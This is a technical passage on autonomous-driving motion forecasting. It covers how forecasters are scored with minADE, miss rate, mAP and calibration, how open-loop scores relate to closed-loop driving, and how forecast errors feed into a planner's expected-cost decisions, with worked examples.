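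Impossible motion also raises the diversity figures, so they need careful interpretation. When the flow model let every vehicle slide sideways, its diversity reached 0.205, the highest in the comparison, but its realism fell. The difference in diversity between the normal settings is probably real, since most of it remained after *Flow-ERD* excluded vehicles that collided or left the road.

Mixture models perform better than their place in the table suggests. In the 2024 challenge, *UniMM* scored 0.7683 with 4 million parameters after training on its own rollouts, well ahead of the 102-million-parameter token model. CAT-K also works on mixtures. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues applied it to a small mixture model that plans the self-driving car's own path, and the share of simulated scenes with a collision fell from 5.7 to 4.2 per cent, whereas further ordinary training raised it to 6.0 per cent.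 A mixture's weakness is that its fixed number of bell curves limits how many distinct movements it can represent at each step.

Speed favours tokens for forecasting in a car. *Flow-ERD* took an average of 2.09 seconds on a data-centre processor to generate one eight-second rollout of all the agents in a scene. That is nearly four times faster than real time, which is good for a simulator, but a forecaster needs hundreds of rollouts in a fraction of a second. MotionLM generated 256 rollouts in 138 milliseconds, though for only two agents, so comparing these figures overstates the gap in speed.

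With tokens, the software can also read the probability of every choice directly from the decoder, which helps with rare futures. Suppose the decoder gives a pedestrian a 0.1 per cent chance of stepping out at the next step. The software can make her step out in 256 of 512 rollouts and count each of those as 0.002 of an ordinary rollout (0.001 divided by 0.5). It then has 256 examples of a future that ordinary sampling would miss 60 per cent of the time, and their combined probability is still 0.1 per cent. The same method works with a mixture model. A flow model has no simple formula for the probability of what it generates, so the software can only draw samples and count.

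## Scoring forecasts and knowing what the scores miss

Engineers score a forecaster by running it on recorded scenes and comparing its predicted paths with the paths the road agents took. The usual scores measure the distance between the two. They are quick to compute and help identify weak models, but they leave out much that matters to a car acting on the forecasts. Researchers also disagree about how well these scores predict how well the car will drive.

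### The standard scores

Suppose a forecaster gives K paths for an agent, usually six, each with a position at T time steps. Let dᵏ(t) be the distance in metres between path k at step t and the agent's recorded position at that moment. Then:

minADE = minₖ [dᵏ(1) + dᵏ(2) + … + dᵏ(T)] / T

minFDE = minₖ dᵏ(T)

The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance between the path a road user actually took and the closest forecast path. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) uses only the distance at the last time step.

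The miss rate is the share of agents for which none of the K predicted paths is close enough to the actual path. Waymo's benchmark sets separate error limits along and across the direction of travel, and the limits widen with the agent's speed and with how far ahead the forecast is.

Mean average precision, or mAP, also uses the probabilities. Agents are grouped into the benchmark's eight manoeuvre classes by what they did. Within each class, all the predicted paths are listed from most to least probable, and each is marked as a hit or a miss. Precision (the share of paths so far that are hits) and recall (the share of agents whose true path has been matched so far) are then calculated down the list. A class gets a high score if the hits come before the misses, and mAP is the mean over the eight classes. If several paths for one agent are hits, mAP counts only the most probable as a hit and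 the others as misses. Soft mAP ignores the others, so near-identical hits don't lower the score.

Waymo computes these scores three, five and eight seconds ahead and averages them over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Which model looks best can depend on the score. In the single-agent results that Seff and colleagues collected, four models each came first on one measure.

| Model | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate | Soft mAP (higher is better) |
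|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | **0.545** | 1.126 | 0.123 | 0.426 |
| HDGT | 0.768 | **1.108** | 0.133 | 0.371 |
| MotionLM | 0.551 | 1.120 | **0.106** | 0.451 |
| MTR-A | 0.564 | 1.134 | 0.116 | **0.459** |

Miss rates depend even more on the task than on the model. MotionLM missed about 11 per cent of single agents but 41 per cent of interacting pairs, where one joint forecast must be accurate for both agents.

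### Two forecasters and a pedestrian at the kerb

None of these scores measures whether the probabilities are right. Suppose 100 pedestrians are in similar situations, and two forecasters, X and Y, predict the same two paths for each: the pedestrian stays at the kerb, or she walks into the road at 1.2 m/s. X gives stepping out a probability of 2 per cent, and Y gives it 40 per cent. The pedestrians who do step out walk at 1.4 m/s.

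For someone who steps out, the closer path falls behind by 0.2 metres every second. Over eight seconds, measured every half second, the average error is 0.85 metres and the final error is 1.6 metres. For someone who stays, both errors are zero. If 40 of the 100 step out, minADE is 0.34 metres for both forecasters. Their miss rates are also equal because they forecast the same paths. Their mAP is equal because mAP uses probabilities only to rank paths, and both forecasters rank staying above stepping out.

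Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. X gave a probability of 2 per cent to an event that happened 40 per cent of the time, a gap of 38 percentage points, while Y has no gap. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. X scores 0.4 × 0.98² + 0.6 × 0.02² = 0.384, and Y scores 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.240.

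The table also includes log loss and weighted ADE. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and token models minimise it in training. Weighted ADE, which Baniodeh and colleagues use alongside minADE, is the sum of each path's average error multiplied by that path's probability. The two right-hand columns repeat the calculation for a place where only 20 of the 100 step out.

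| Score (lower is better) | X, 40 step out | Y, 40 step out | X, 20 step out | Y, 20 step out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minADE (m) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| minFDE (m) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weighted ADE (m) | 2.40 | 2.79 | 1.25 | 2.41 |
| Calibration gap (points) | 38 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Brier score | 0.384 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| Log loss | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Weighted ADE includes the probabilities, but it ranks X first even when Y's probabilities are exactly right. The score is linear in the probabilities, so a forecaster scores best by putting all its weight on the path with the smallest expected error, which here means never predicting that anyone steps out.

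The right-hand columns also show a problem with the Brier score. X is now 18 points too low and Y is 20 points too high, and X has a slightly better Brier score. Yet at the ten-to-one penalty used earlier, with its braking threshold of about 9 per cent, a car using X's forecasts never brakes. If everyone who steps out in front of it is hit, the total penalty is 20 × 10 = 200, while a car using Y's forecasts brakes every time and has a penalty of 80 for its false alarms. Log loss ranks Y first because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. But if a future is missing from all of a model's rollouts, its estimated probability is zero and the loss is infinite when it happens, so engineers have to set a small minimum probability or read the probabilities from the decoder.

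A well-calibrated forecaster can still fail to distinguish pedestrians who will step out from those who won't. Suppose 40 of 100 pedestrians step out. A forecaster that gives all 100 a probability of 40 per cent is well calibrated. Another gives 70 per cent to 50 of them, of whom 35 step out, and 10 per cent to the other 50, of whom 5 do. It is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is better, at 0.15 instead of 0.24.

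Real forecasters output many probabilities, so an engineer groups the forecasts into bands and compares the average forecast probability in each band with the observed frequency. The lowest bands matter most for safety and need the most data. If none of n pedestrians steps out, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The engineer therefore needs around 3,000 cases in which nobody steps out to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, roughly the braking threshold suggested earlier for pedestrians.

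### What else the standard scores leave out

Best-of-six scoring rewards forecasts that spread out, because only the closest of the six paths counts. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple physics-only forecasters. One extends an agent's current speed and heading, and the other makes six guesses by adding small turns, acceleration and braking. In 50 difficult scenes, the six guesses cut minADE from 2.93 to 1.52 metres, though neither forecaster has any information about the road or the other agents. Some of that gain is useful, since real drivers do brake and turn, but a planner that planned for all six guesses would often brake unnecessarily.

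Averages hide rare manoeuvres. If U-turns make up one case in 500 and a forecaster misses every one, its miss rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. mAP is better here because it weights its eight classes equally, so failing completely on one lowers the highest possible score by an eighth. But it has no class for emergency braking or for a pedestrian who steps out and then back. Averages also hide difficult scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues measured a minADE of 0.57 metres for Wayformer over about 154,000 examples from nuPlan, a large set of recorded driving, and 0.87 metres in 50 scenes they chose because the car and another road user were on course to reach the same point at nearly the same time.

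The standard scores also give every agent the same weight, whether or not it affects the car's plan. Counting only nearby agents does not solve the problem. As Ivanovic and Pavone note, the agents closest to the car are often pedestrians on the pavement who do not affect its plan.

Recorded road users never react to the car being tested. If new software would have pulled out a second earlier than the human driver did, the other drivers in the recording won't brake in response. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), existing benchmarks typically evaluate forecasts made independently of the car's own plan, so a forecaster doesn't score higher for accurately predicting how others would respond if the car pulled out.

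Finally, benchmarks score one forecast per scene, while a car makes new ones many times a second. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far the predicted position for a given moment shifts from one forecast to the next, divided by the agent's speed. Predictions from AutoBot, a small forecaster, shifted about twice as much as those from the larger MTR (5.46 against 2.61). If the planner follows only the most probable path, these shifts can make the car jerk between plans.

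### Weighting errors by their effect on the car's plan

Several groups have tried to score errors by what they do to the car's plan. An early example scores object detection rather than forecasting. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds. They run it twice, once with the true objects in the scene and once with the objects a detector found. At each future time this gives two probability maps over small squares of road, P and Q. The planning KL divergence, or PKL, adds up the difference between the maps over all the future times:

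PKL = Σ over times of KL(P ‖ Q), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over squares of P × log(P / Q)

PKL is zero when the detector is perfect or misses something that doesn't affect the plan. It gave more weight to missed vehicles that were close or fast, although no one programmed it to do so. When PKL and standard scores differed on which scene had the worse detections, people chose the same scene as PKL 79 per cent of the time.

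The same calculation would work for forecasts, but it treats opposite errors alike, even when one may kill someone and the other only inconveniences a passenger. Suppose the planner has a 0.9 probability of stopping for a pedestrian when given the truth, and a 0.1 probability when the detector misses her. The divergence is about 1.76. If the detector instead reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the probability of stopping rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again about 1.76.

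PKL also depends on the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone object that the planner could cause a bad score, and that a better planner might tolerate the same errors. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) accepts this dependence but concludes that engineers should validate the planner first and compare only scores from the same planner.

Ivanovic and Pavone use a planning cost function learned from human driving instead of a complete planner. Their weighted score is the average over agents of f × error, where f is at least 1 and grows with how sensitive the cost is to that agent's forecast. As the opening section showed, this weighting does not increase the penalty for a falsely reassuring forecast. Sorting agents by sensitivity gave more encouraging results. On recorded driving in Boston and Singapore, the forecaster Trajectron++ had its smallest errors for the vehicles that mattered most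 to the plan, but did worst on pedestrians of moderate importance. An engineer can use this kind of breakdown without trusting the exact weights.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies the idea to training, using a loss that reflects how forecast errors affect the car's control. It tests the resulting forecasters by driving in a simulator.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) propose a score that changes with the scene. They estimate the probability that a scene is critical, then weight the spread of the forecasts by that probability and the negative of the average error by the remaining probability. A forecaster therefore scores well by giving varied forecasts at a busy junction and accurate ones on an empty highway. They ran three learned forecasters with one planner in 9,059 recorded scenarios and measured the correlation between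 each forecasting score and a driving score that combines safety, comfort and efficiency.

| Forecaster | Correlation of low average error with good driving | Correlation of spread alone | Correlation of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | −0.34 | −0.59 | +0.22 |
| AutoBot | −0.37 | +0.61 | +0.27 |
| Wayformer | −0.40 | −0.59 | +0.18 |

In the first column, larger errors go with better driving, and speed is a more likely explanation than accuracy making driving worse. The correlations are across scenes rather than across forecasters. Errors in metres are larger in fast scenes, and efficiency is part of the driving score, so fast scenes can have both large errors and high driving scores. The combined score's correlation has the right sign for all three forecasters, but a correlation of 0.27 explains only about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation for spread alone changes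 sign from one forecaster to the next. Spread also measures only the area the paths cover, so a forecaster that scattered paths at random would score well on it in critical scenes.

### Do better scores mean better driving?

Engineers tune forecasters mainly on open-loop scores, which compare outputs with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control a simulated car, whose actions change what happens next. Several studies have found little or no connection between open-loop scores and closed-loop results, but Waymo has found a close connection.

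Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. The open-loop score measures how closely the planner's eight-second path for the car matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop scores, the planner drives for 15 seconds in nuPlan's simulator and is scored on collisions, progress, comfort and keeping to the road. All scores run from 0 to 100.

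| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, traffic reacts | Closed-loop, traffic replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a car-following rule published in 2000 | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 variants of that rule and picks one | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Open, a small network | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 80 | 94 |

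PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner in the comparison, although its only inputs were the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. In simulation, its small errors built up until the car left the road, an example of covariate shift. The rule-based planners drove acceptably in simulation but had lower open-loop scores because they often chose a different lane or speed from the human driver.

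*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the reacting traffic also follows IDM, which may favour an IDM planner. This can't be the main reason for IDM's good result, since the planner scored almost the same with replayed traffic. But the study tested plans for the car, not forecasts of other agents. PDM-Closed does use forecasts, though only the simplest kind, which assumes that each agent keeps its current velocity. Without them, its score fell from 92 to 86.

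In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained ten forecasters on about 48,000 scenarios from a simulator. They then tested eight of them in the simulator, leaving out two that were too slow. Each was paired with two planners in turn and run in 50 scenarios with each planner. A forecaster's average error on recorded data did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, driving even tended to be better when the forecaster had larger errors.

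When Tran and colleagues measured forecast errors while the car drove using each forecaster, larger errors did go with worse driving. They attribute 77.0 per cent of the original mismatch with the simpler planner, and 70.3 per cent with the better one, to what they call the dynamics gap. A car using a different forecaster behaves differently, other road users respond to it, and the forecaster then faces situations that are not in the recording. These percentages are rough because they come from only eight forecasters.

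The time needed to compute a forecast also affected the driving score. With the simulator running in real time, the score was 0.753 for a constant-velocity forecast, which took a millisecond, and 0.637 for LaneGCN, a neural network that took 24 milliseconds. Running the simulator 30 times slower allowed more computing time and narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.761 and 0.742.

Bouzidi and colleagues paired learned forecasters and smaller versions of them with two planners in their 50 interactive scenes. The simple planner uses only each agent's most probable path, while the contingency planner prepares for several possible paths.

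| Forecaster | Parameters (millions) | minADE in the scenes (m) | Driving score, simple planner | Driving score, contingency planner | Scenes with an at-fault collision, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | – | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 1 of 50 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 3 of 50 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 4 of 50 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 1 of 50 |
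| AutoBot | 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 4 of 50 |

MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters than MTR and larger errors, but driving was at least as good with it. The difference between one and four collisions in 50 scenes could easily be chance, so the result supports the idea that a few centimetres of minADE make little difference more than the idea that small models are safer. The planner mattered more, since driving improved with the contingency planner for every forecaster in the table, and with the simple planner even perfect forecasts led to collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes.

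### Waymo's result and how it fits

Baniodeh and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in their scaling study. They trained token forecasters on 447,000 hours of human driving to predict 11 seconds ahead for eight agents at a time. As they increased the training computation more than a hundredfold, the training loss, minADE and weighted ADE all fell.

They then turned each forecaster into a planner for the car. Short extra training taught it to follow a given route, using about a thousandth of the computation used to train even the smallest model. In 30-second simulations, the software drew 128 possible paths for the car every tenth of a second. It chose one that was close on average to the others, with a bonus for progress, and drove the first tenth of a second of that path. Some of the other road users followed recorded paths, and others were controlled by learned models that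 could react to the car.

A scenario counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the training computation grew, along a curve similar to that of the training loss. The report concludes from this that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. It plots the failures but does not state how many there were or how many were collisions.

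Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, whereas they kept one simple design and changed only its scale. Among models of the same design, the one with the lower loss has probably learned more about driving. But when a network that copies human paths is compared with a rule that follows the car ahead, open-loop scores mostly measure how closely each one matches the human driver.

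Two other choices probably helped Waymo's result. First, two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human driver's progress, so the closed-loop measure partly rewards imitation and should improve as a model gets better at predicting human driving. Second, Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the progress bonus so that all the models drove about equally assertively. Assertiveness can change scores considerably. When Dauner and colleagues lowered the maximum acceleration of the IDM rule from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54.

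The amount of data may also matter. Waymo trained its models on more than 300 times as much driving as the nuPlan dataset contains, and a model trained on more examples of cars drifting and recovering should be less prone to covariate shift. Nobody has yet tested this by training the nuPlan planners on a comparable amount of data.

The Waymo experiment used the forecaster itself as the planner, so it did not test whether better forecasts of other agents help a separate planner. Tran and colleagues and Bouzidi and colleagues did test this, on a much smaller scale. The evidence supports using open-loop scores to compare versions of one design as it grows, but not to choose between different designs or to decide that a car is ready for the road.

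### Scores to demand

Anyone judging a forecaster should ask for at least the scores below.

| Score | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| minADE and minFDE at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and separately whether the closest path ends ahead of or behind the agent | Wrong timing, including a forecast of free road that will not exist |
| Miss rate for single agents and for interacting pairs | Missing modes, ignored interactions, motion the model cannot express |
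| Calibration by probability band, Brier score and log loss for named events, such as "enters the car's path" and "stops" | Wrong probabilities |
| Share of scenes in which the forecast paths of two agents overlap | Ignored interactions |
| An error weighted by its effect on the plan, with the planner or cost function named | Errors that matter to the car |
| Shift between successive forecasts, and time taken per forecast | Unstable or late forecasts |
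| Closed-loop results with the planner the car will use | Failures that appear only when the car acts on the forecasts |

Each open-loop score needs a breakdown by agent type, manoeuvre and place. Three agent types and eight manoeuvres make 24 groups for every city, and the hazard list adds others, such as pedestrians who step back and vehicles under tow. Place matters because forecasts are often less accurate outside the training data. Bouzidi and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth, and minADE rose from 0.50 to 0.57 metres for Wayformer and from 0.60 to 0.69 metres for AutoBot. They call these increases in error minor, but a new city may also have trams, or traffic on the other side of the road.

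The supplier should report the number of cases in each group alongside its score. A forecaster that misses none of 30 cyclists turning left could still have a true miss rate of about 10 per cent. If a group has too few cases, the supplier should say so and collect more, because merging it with a larger group would hide the shortage.

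## Tracing a forecast error into the driving plan

A forecast error does harm only if it leads the planner to choose a bad path. Some small errors cause a crash, even though some larger ones don't change the path at all. To tell which errors are harmful, an engineer has to trace the forecast through the planner's calculations.

### Choosing a path by expected cost

The planner starts with a set of candidate paths for the car and works out what each would cost under each mode. The cost adds up penalties for collisions, passing too close, leaving the lane, harsh braking and lost time. The planner then weights the costs by the forecast probabilities:

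expected cost of a path = sum over modes of (probability of the mode × cost of the path if that mode happens)

The planner picks the path with the lowest expected cost, follows it for a fraction of a second, and starts again with a new forecast. Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021) describe this in *LookOut* as the approach of most planners.

The numbers in this example are invented. A self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the left of two lanes. Forty-five metres ahead, another car is edging out of a driveway on the right. In the forecast mode "pulls out", the other car crosses both lanes to turn left. When the self-driving car arrives 2.25 seconds later, the other car has cleared the right lane and is blocking the left one. In the mode "stops", the other car halts with its front end in the right lane.

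| Option | Cost if the other car pulls out | Cost if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed in the left lane | 1,000 (hits its side) | 0 |
| Brake hard and stop short | 20 | 20 |
| Change to the right lane and pass behind it | 5 | 250 (clips its front end) |

Hard braking costs 20 in both modes because it is uncomfortable, takes time and may cause a rear-end crash. If p is the probability of "pulls out", the expected cost is 1,000p for keeping speed, 20 for braking hard and 5p + 250(1 − p) for changing lane.

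| Option | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 100 | 500 | 950 |
| Brake | **20** | **20** | 20 |
| Change lane | 225.5 | 127.5 | **17.25** |

The car switches from keeping speed to braking at p = 0.02, and from braking to changing lane at about p = 0.94. An error that moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore doesn't change what the car does, but one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.95 sends the car into the right lane.

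Suppose the true probability that the other car pulls out is 0.5, but the forecaster gives 0.95. The planner calculates an expected cost of 17.25 for the lane change, which is less than the cost of 20 for braking, so it changes lanes. The true expected cost of the lane change is 127.5, more than six times the cost of braking. Changing lanes saves 15 points over braking if the other car pulls out, but adds 230 if it stops. The Zoox crash in Las Vegas may have happened in a similar way.

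The driving plan depends on the penalties as well as the probabilities. *RACP* (2024) describes a planner that multiplies the probability of a collision by a severity calculated from the two vehicles' masses and their relative speed. That formula would give the two crashes here almost the same severity, because it ignores which part of the car is hit. If both crashes had a penalty of 1,000, the second flip would move to 0.985, and the car would brake at 0.95.

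Some planners use only part of the forecast. In this example, a planner that considers only the most likely mode would never brake. It would keep its speed when p is below 0.5 and change lanes when p is above 0.5, even though braking is the best choice for nearly all intermediate values of p.

Planning for the average future is no safer. If the other car's front end would be 8.6 metres out in one mode, with probability p = 0.1, and 1.5 metres out in the other, its average position is 2.2 metres out. That is inside the right lane, so keeping speed in the left lane appears safe. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the average looks harmless although one unlikely branch is disastrous.

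### Late braking after a missed mode

If the forecast lacks a mode, the sum has no term for it. Without "pulls out", the sum for keeping speed is zero, so the planner keeps speed until the other car's movement makes the forecaster add the mode. The table shows the effect of this delay in the example, assuming the brakes act at once.

| Braking starts | Distance left | Dry road, 7 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² |
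|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 45 m | Stops 16 m short | Hits at 23 km/h |
| 0.5 s late | 35 m | Stops 6 m short | Hits at 39 km/h |
| 1 s late | 25 m | Hits at 25 km/h | Hits at 51 km/h |
| 1.5 s late | 15 m | Hits at 50 km/h | Hits at 60 km/h |

On a dry road the car needs 29 metres to stop, so if a warning comes one second late, the car has about 4 metres too little room. Braking alone can no longer prevent the crash once the delay exceeds 0.8 seconds. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call the states from which no steering or braking can avoid failure the "inevitable failure set". A planner that responds only after a hazard becomes apparent cannot prevent a failure once the car is in that set.

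In the logs, the probability of the path the agent eventually took stays near zero for many updates and then jumps. A few tenths of a second later, the car's deceleration goes from zero to its limit. An engineer can measure the delay by comparing the moment when that path's forecast probability first became high enough to change the plan (0.02 in the example) with the last moment when ordinary braking would have been enough. This is worth doing for every hard stop, since near misses are far more common than crashes.

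The log has to record the forecast modes and their probabilities at every update, the planner's score for each candidate path, and the path chosen. An engineer can then replace the forecast with what actually happened and rerun the planner. If the new plan is safe, the forecast was at fault. If it still leads to a crash, the fault is in the planner or its scoring. This must have been the case in the scenes where Bouzidi and colleagues' simple planner crashed despite perfect forecasts.

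### Braking or swerving for nothing

In the example, an increase from 0.01 to 0.03 changes the plan from keeping speed to braking hard. Errors of this size are far too small to notice in an average score, but a car that passes hundreds of driveways a day will often be near the threshold.

A false alarm appears in the logs as hard braking that the planner releases about a second later, while the other agent never enters the car's path. Some cases that fit this pattern are not false alarms. The other driver may have stayed put because the self-driving car braked, or a pedestrian may have stepped back. Replaying the scene in a simulator where other road users can react, with the car holding its speed, helps distinguish these cases from false alarms.

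An unnecessary swerve produces a peak in sideways acceleration, often towards a space that the forecast showed as empty. In the example, it is the more dangerous false alarm because it puts the car into the lane where the other car has stopped.

The probability p matters more when there is traffic behind the car. If a motorcycle is following so closely that the penalty for hard braking is 200 instead of 20, braking is hardly ever the best option. The planner keeps its speed when p is below about 0.2 and changes lane when p is higher. Braking was the only choice that was reasonable in both modes, so without it, whether the car crashes depends on the forecast being right.

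### Forecasts that flip between updates

A planner that recalculates ten times a second can change its decision each time. If p alternates between 0.92 and 0.96, the planner alternates between braking and changing lane, and completes neither. Even alternating between braking and keeping speed is dangerous. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² for half the time slows at an average of 3.5 m/s² and needs 57 metres to stop. That is 12 metres more than it has, so it crashes even though each decision to brake was right.

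In the logs, the chosen manoeuvre changes repeatedly while the scene changes little, and the brake commands come in short pulses. A common fix is to switch plans only when the new one scores better than the current one by some margin. This steadies the car but also delays necessary switches.

Another remedy is to update the probabilities from what the agent does instead of adopting those in each new forecast. The planner in *RACP* keeps a probability for each mode of an agent's intention. At every update, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the agent's latest position under that mode, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If p starts at 0.5 and the latest position is 1.5 times as likely under "pulls out", p rises only to 0.6, so one noisy measurement is less likely to flip the plan.

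The method assumes that each measurement is independent evidence. Tracking errors often last several updates, and counting the same error seven times would raise p to 0.945, enough to make the car in the example move into the right lane.

### Separate forecasts that collide

When the forecaster predicts each agent's path separately, the planner may prepare for a combination of paths that cannot happen. Cui, Casas and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where either the north-south or the east-west traffic can flow, but not both. A planner that samples each driver's path independently will place both streams in the junction at once and wait even though there is already a gap.

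The same mistake can hide a danger. Suppose the self-driving car is following a van, and a pedestrian ahead of the van is about to cross. The system forecasts each of them separately, predicting that the van will keep its speed, because vans usually do, and that the pedestrian will cross. Each forecast can be the most likely path for that agent, but if she crosses, the van will brake. The planner doesn't account for the braking, so the car follows too closely.

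To find these cases, an engineer can search the logs for moments when forecast paths put two agents in the same place at the same time, then check whether the car's plan relied on either path. On Waymo's test data for interacting pairs, Seff and colleagues found such overlaps in 7.5 per cent of a simple baseline network's forecasts and 2.6 per cent of MotionLM's, so they are common enough to search for even with a good joint forecaster.

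### Caution that stops the car

Ten pedestrians are standing at the kerb, and the forecaster gives each a 0.5 per cent chance of stepping out. If the planner treats them as independent, the chance that at least one steps out is 4.9 per cent, above the 2 per cent at which the car in this example brakes. The 0.5 per cent may be just the minimum probability that an engineer set to keep the log loss finite, in which case that setting would make the car stop beside any bus queue of ten people.

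In the extreme case, which researchers call the frozen robot problem, every path seems too risky and the vehicle does not move. This happens when forecasts are too spread out or when the planner prepares for the worst case however unlikely. In the driveway example, a worst-case planner would always brake, even at p = 0.001. In the logs, the car stands still or creeps while no agent is in its way, and the events it waits for hardly ever happen. The lowest probability bands of a calibration check show the same fault across many scenes.

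Too much uncertainty in a forecast can also lead a planner to accept a dangerous path. Suppose the planner rejects any path with more than a 5 per cent collision probability at any moment, and the car covers 10 square metres. If the forecast places a pedestrian somewhere in 100 square metres around the path, the probability is about 10 per cent and the planner rejects the path. If a less certain forecast widens that area to 400 square metres, the probability falls to 2.5 per cent and the planner accepts the path. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, call this probability dilution. In their simulations of a small wheeled robot among pedestrians in a corridor, overconfident inputs led to safety violations, and underconfident ones led to freezing or dilution.

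Better calibration helps with both faults. According to *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), a planner reached its goal without a collision more often when it used forecasters retrained to estimate their uncertainty more accurately. But its routes were somewhat longer and slower, because it took detours or waited for pedestrians to pass.

### Mistaking correlation for reaction

The opening section described a self-driving car stopped behind another car. Its forecaster wrongly predicts that the car in front will move off if the self-driving car does. The expected-cost formula shows how large the error can be.

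Suppose that at a certain junction the leader moves off within two seconds in 30 per cent of recordings, and that followers almost never move unless the leader has. The leader will then have moved in, say, 99 per cent of the recordings in which the follower moved. If a planner conditions its forecast on the self-driving car moving forward behind the leader, it gives the leader a 99 per cent chance of moving and estimates the risk of a collision at 1 per cent. But the self-driving car's plan has no influence on the leader, who still has a 30 per cent chance of moving, so the true risk is 70 per cent.

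Seff and colleagues measured how this kind of conditioning affects forecasting scores by fixing one agent of each pair on its recorded path and having MotionLM forecast the other. In their table, "causal" means step-by-step conditioning and "acausal" means conditioning on the whole future.

| What the model receives about the first agent's future | minADE (m) | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
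| Nothing (marginal forecast) | 0.607 | 0.141 | 0.395 |
| Its path so far, step by step (causal) | 0.600 | 0.138 | 0.410 |
| Its whole path (acausal) | 0.590 | 0.134 | 0.427 |

The soft mAP gains mentioned earlier were 3.7 per cent for the causal model and 8.2 per cent for the acausal one. The acausal model scores better because a recorded follower moved in response to the leader, so the model can infer the leader's motion from the follower's path. On the road, the path that the planner is evaluating is only a proposal, and it contains no information about what the leader will do. A planner that relies on this inference will approve moves that run into the car in front.

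Conditioning step by step reduces the problem but does not remove it. Once the self-driving car has moved for half a second in a rollout, the leader's later tokens can depend on that movement. In recordings, two queued cars often set off together because a light has turned green, so the model may still forecast from the self-driving car's movement that the leader is about to go. Seff and colleagues do not claim that MotionLM captures cause and effect, and they compared forecasting scores, not how well a planner drove using the forecasts.

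An engineer can look for this error by forecasting the leader's path twice, with and without the self-driving car's proposed path as an input. A large difference between the two forecasts is a warning sign when the agent is ahead and has no reason to respond to the car behind. The planner can use the unconditioned forecast for such agents and keep conditioning for those that may react, such as a driver in the next lane during a merge.

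### Plans that keep an escape open

The planner will have a new forecast a tenth of a second later, and within a second or two it will usually be clear which mode is happening. The expected-cost formula ignores this and treats the car as if it had to commit to one path for the whole forecast. In contingency planning, the planner instead chooses one short opening movement that suits all the modes and a separate continuation for each. The branching time is when the continuations split.

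In the driveway example, the plan could open with gentle braking at 3 m/s². This would give the self-driving car 1.6 seconds before it is too late to stop, compared with 0.8 seconds at full speed. After 1.5 seconds, the other car's front end would be more than 4 metres out if it is crossing and 1.5 metres out if it has stopped, so the modes are easy to tell apart. The self-driving car then either brakes hard or speeds up again.

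If gentle braking carries a penalty of 2 and a later hard stop adds 20, the expected penalty is 2 + 20p, where p is the probability that the hard stop is needed. This gives 4 at p = 0.1 and 12 at p = 0.5, compared with 20 for braking hard at once. Braking gently first is just as safe, and the car brakes hard only when it needs to.

Cui, Casas and colleagues tested a planner of this kind in simulations built from difficult recorded scenes. It chooses a one-second opening by adding two terms:

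cost of an opening = its worst cost over all the futures + sum over futures of (probability × cost of the best continuation)

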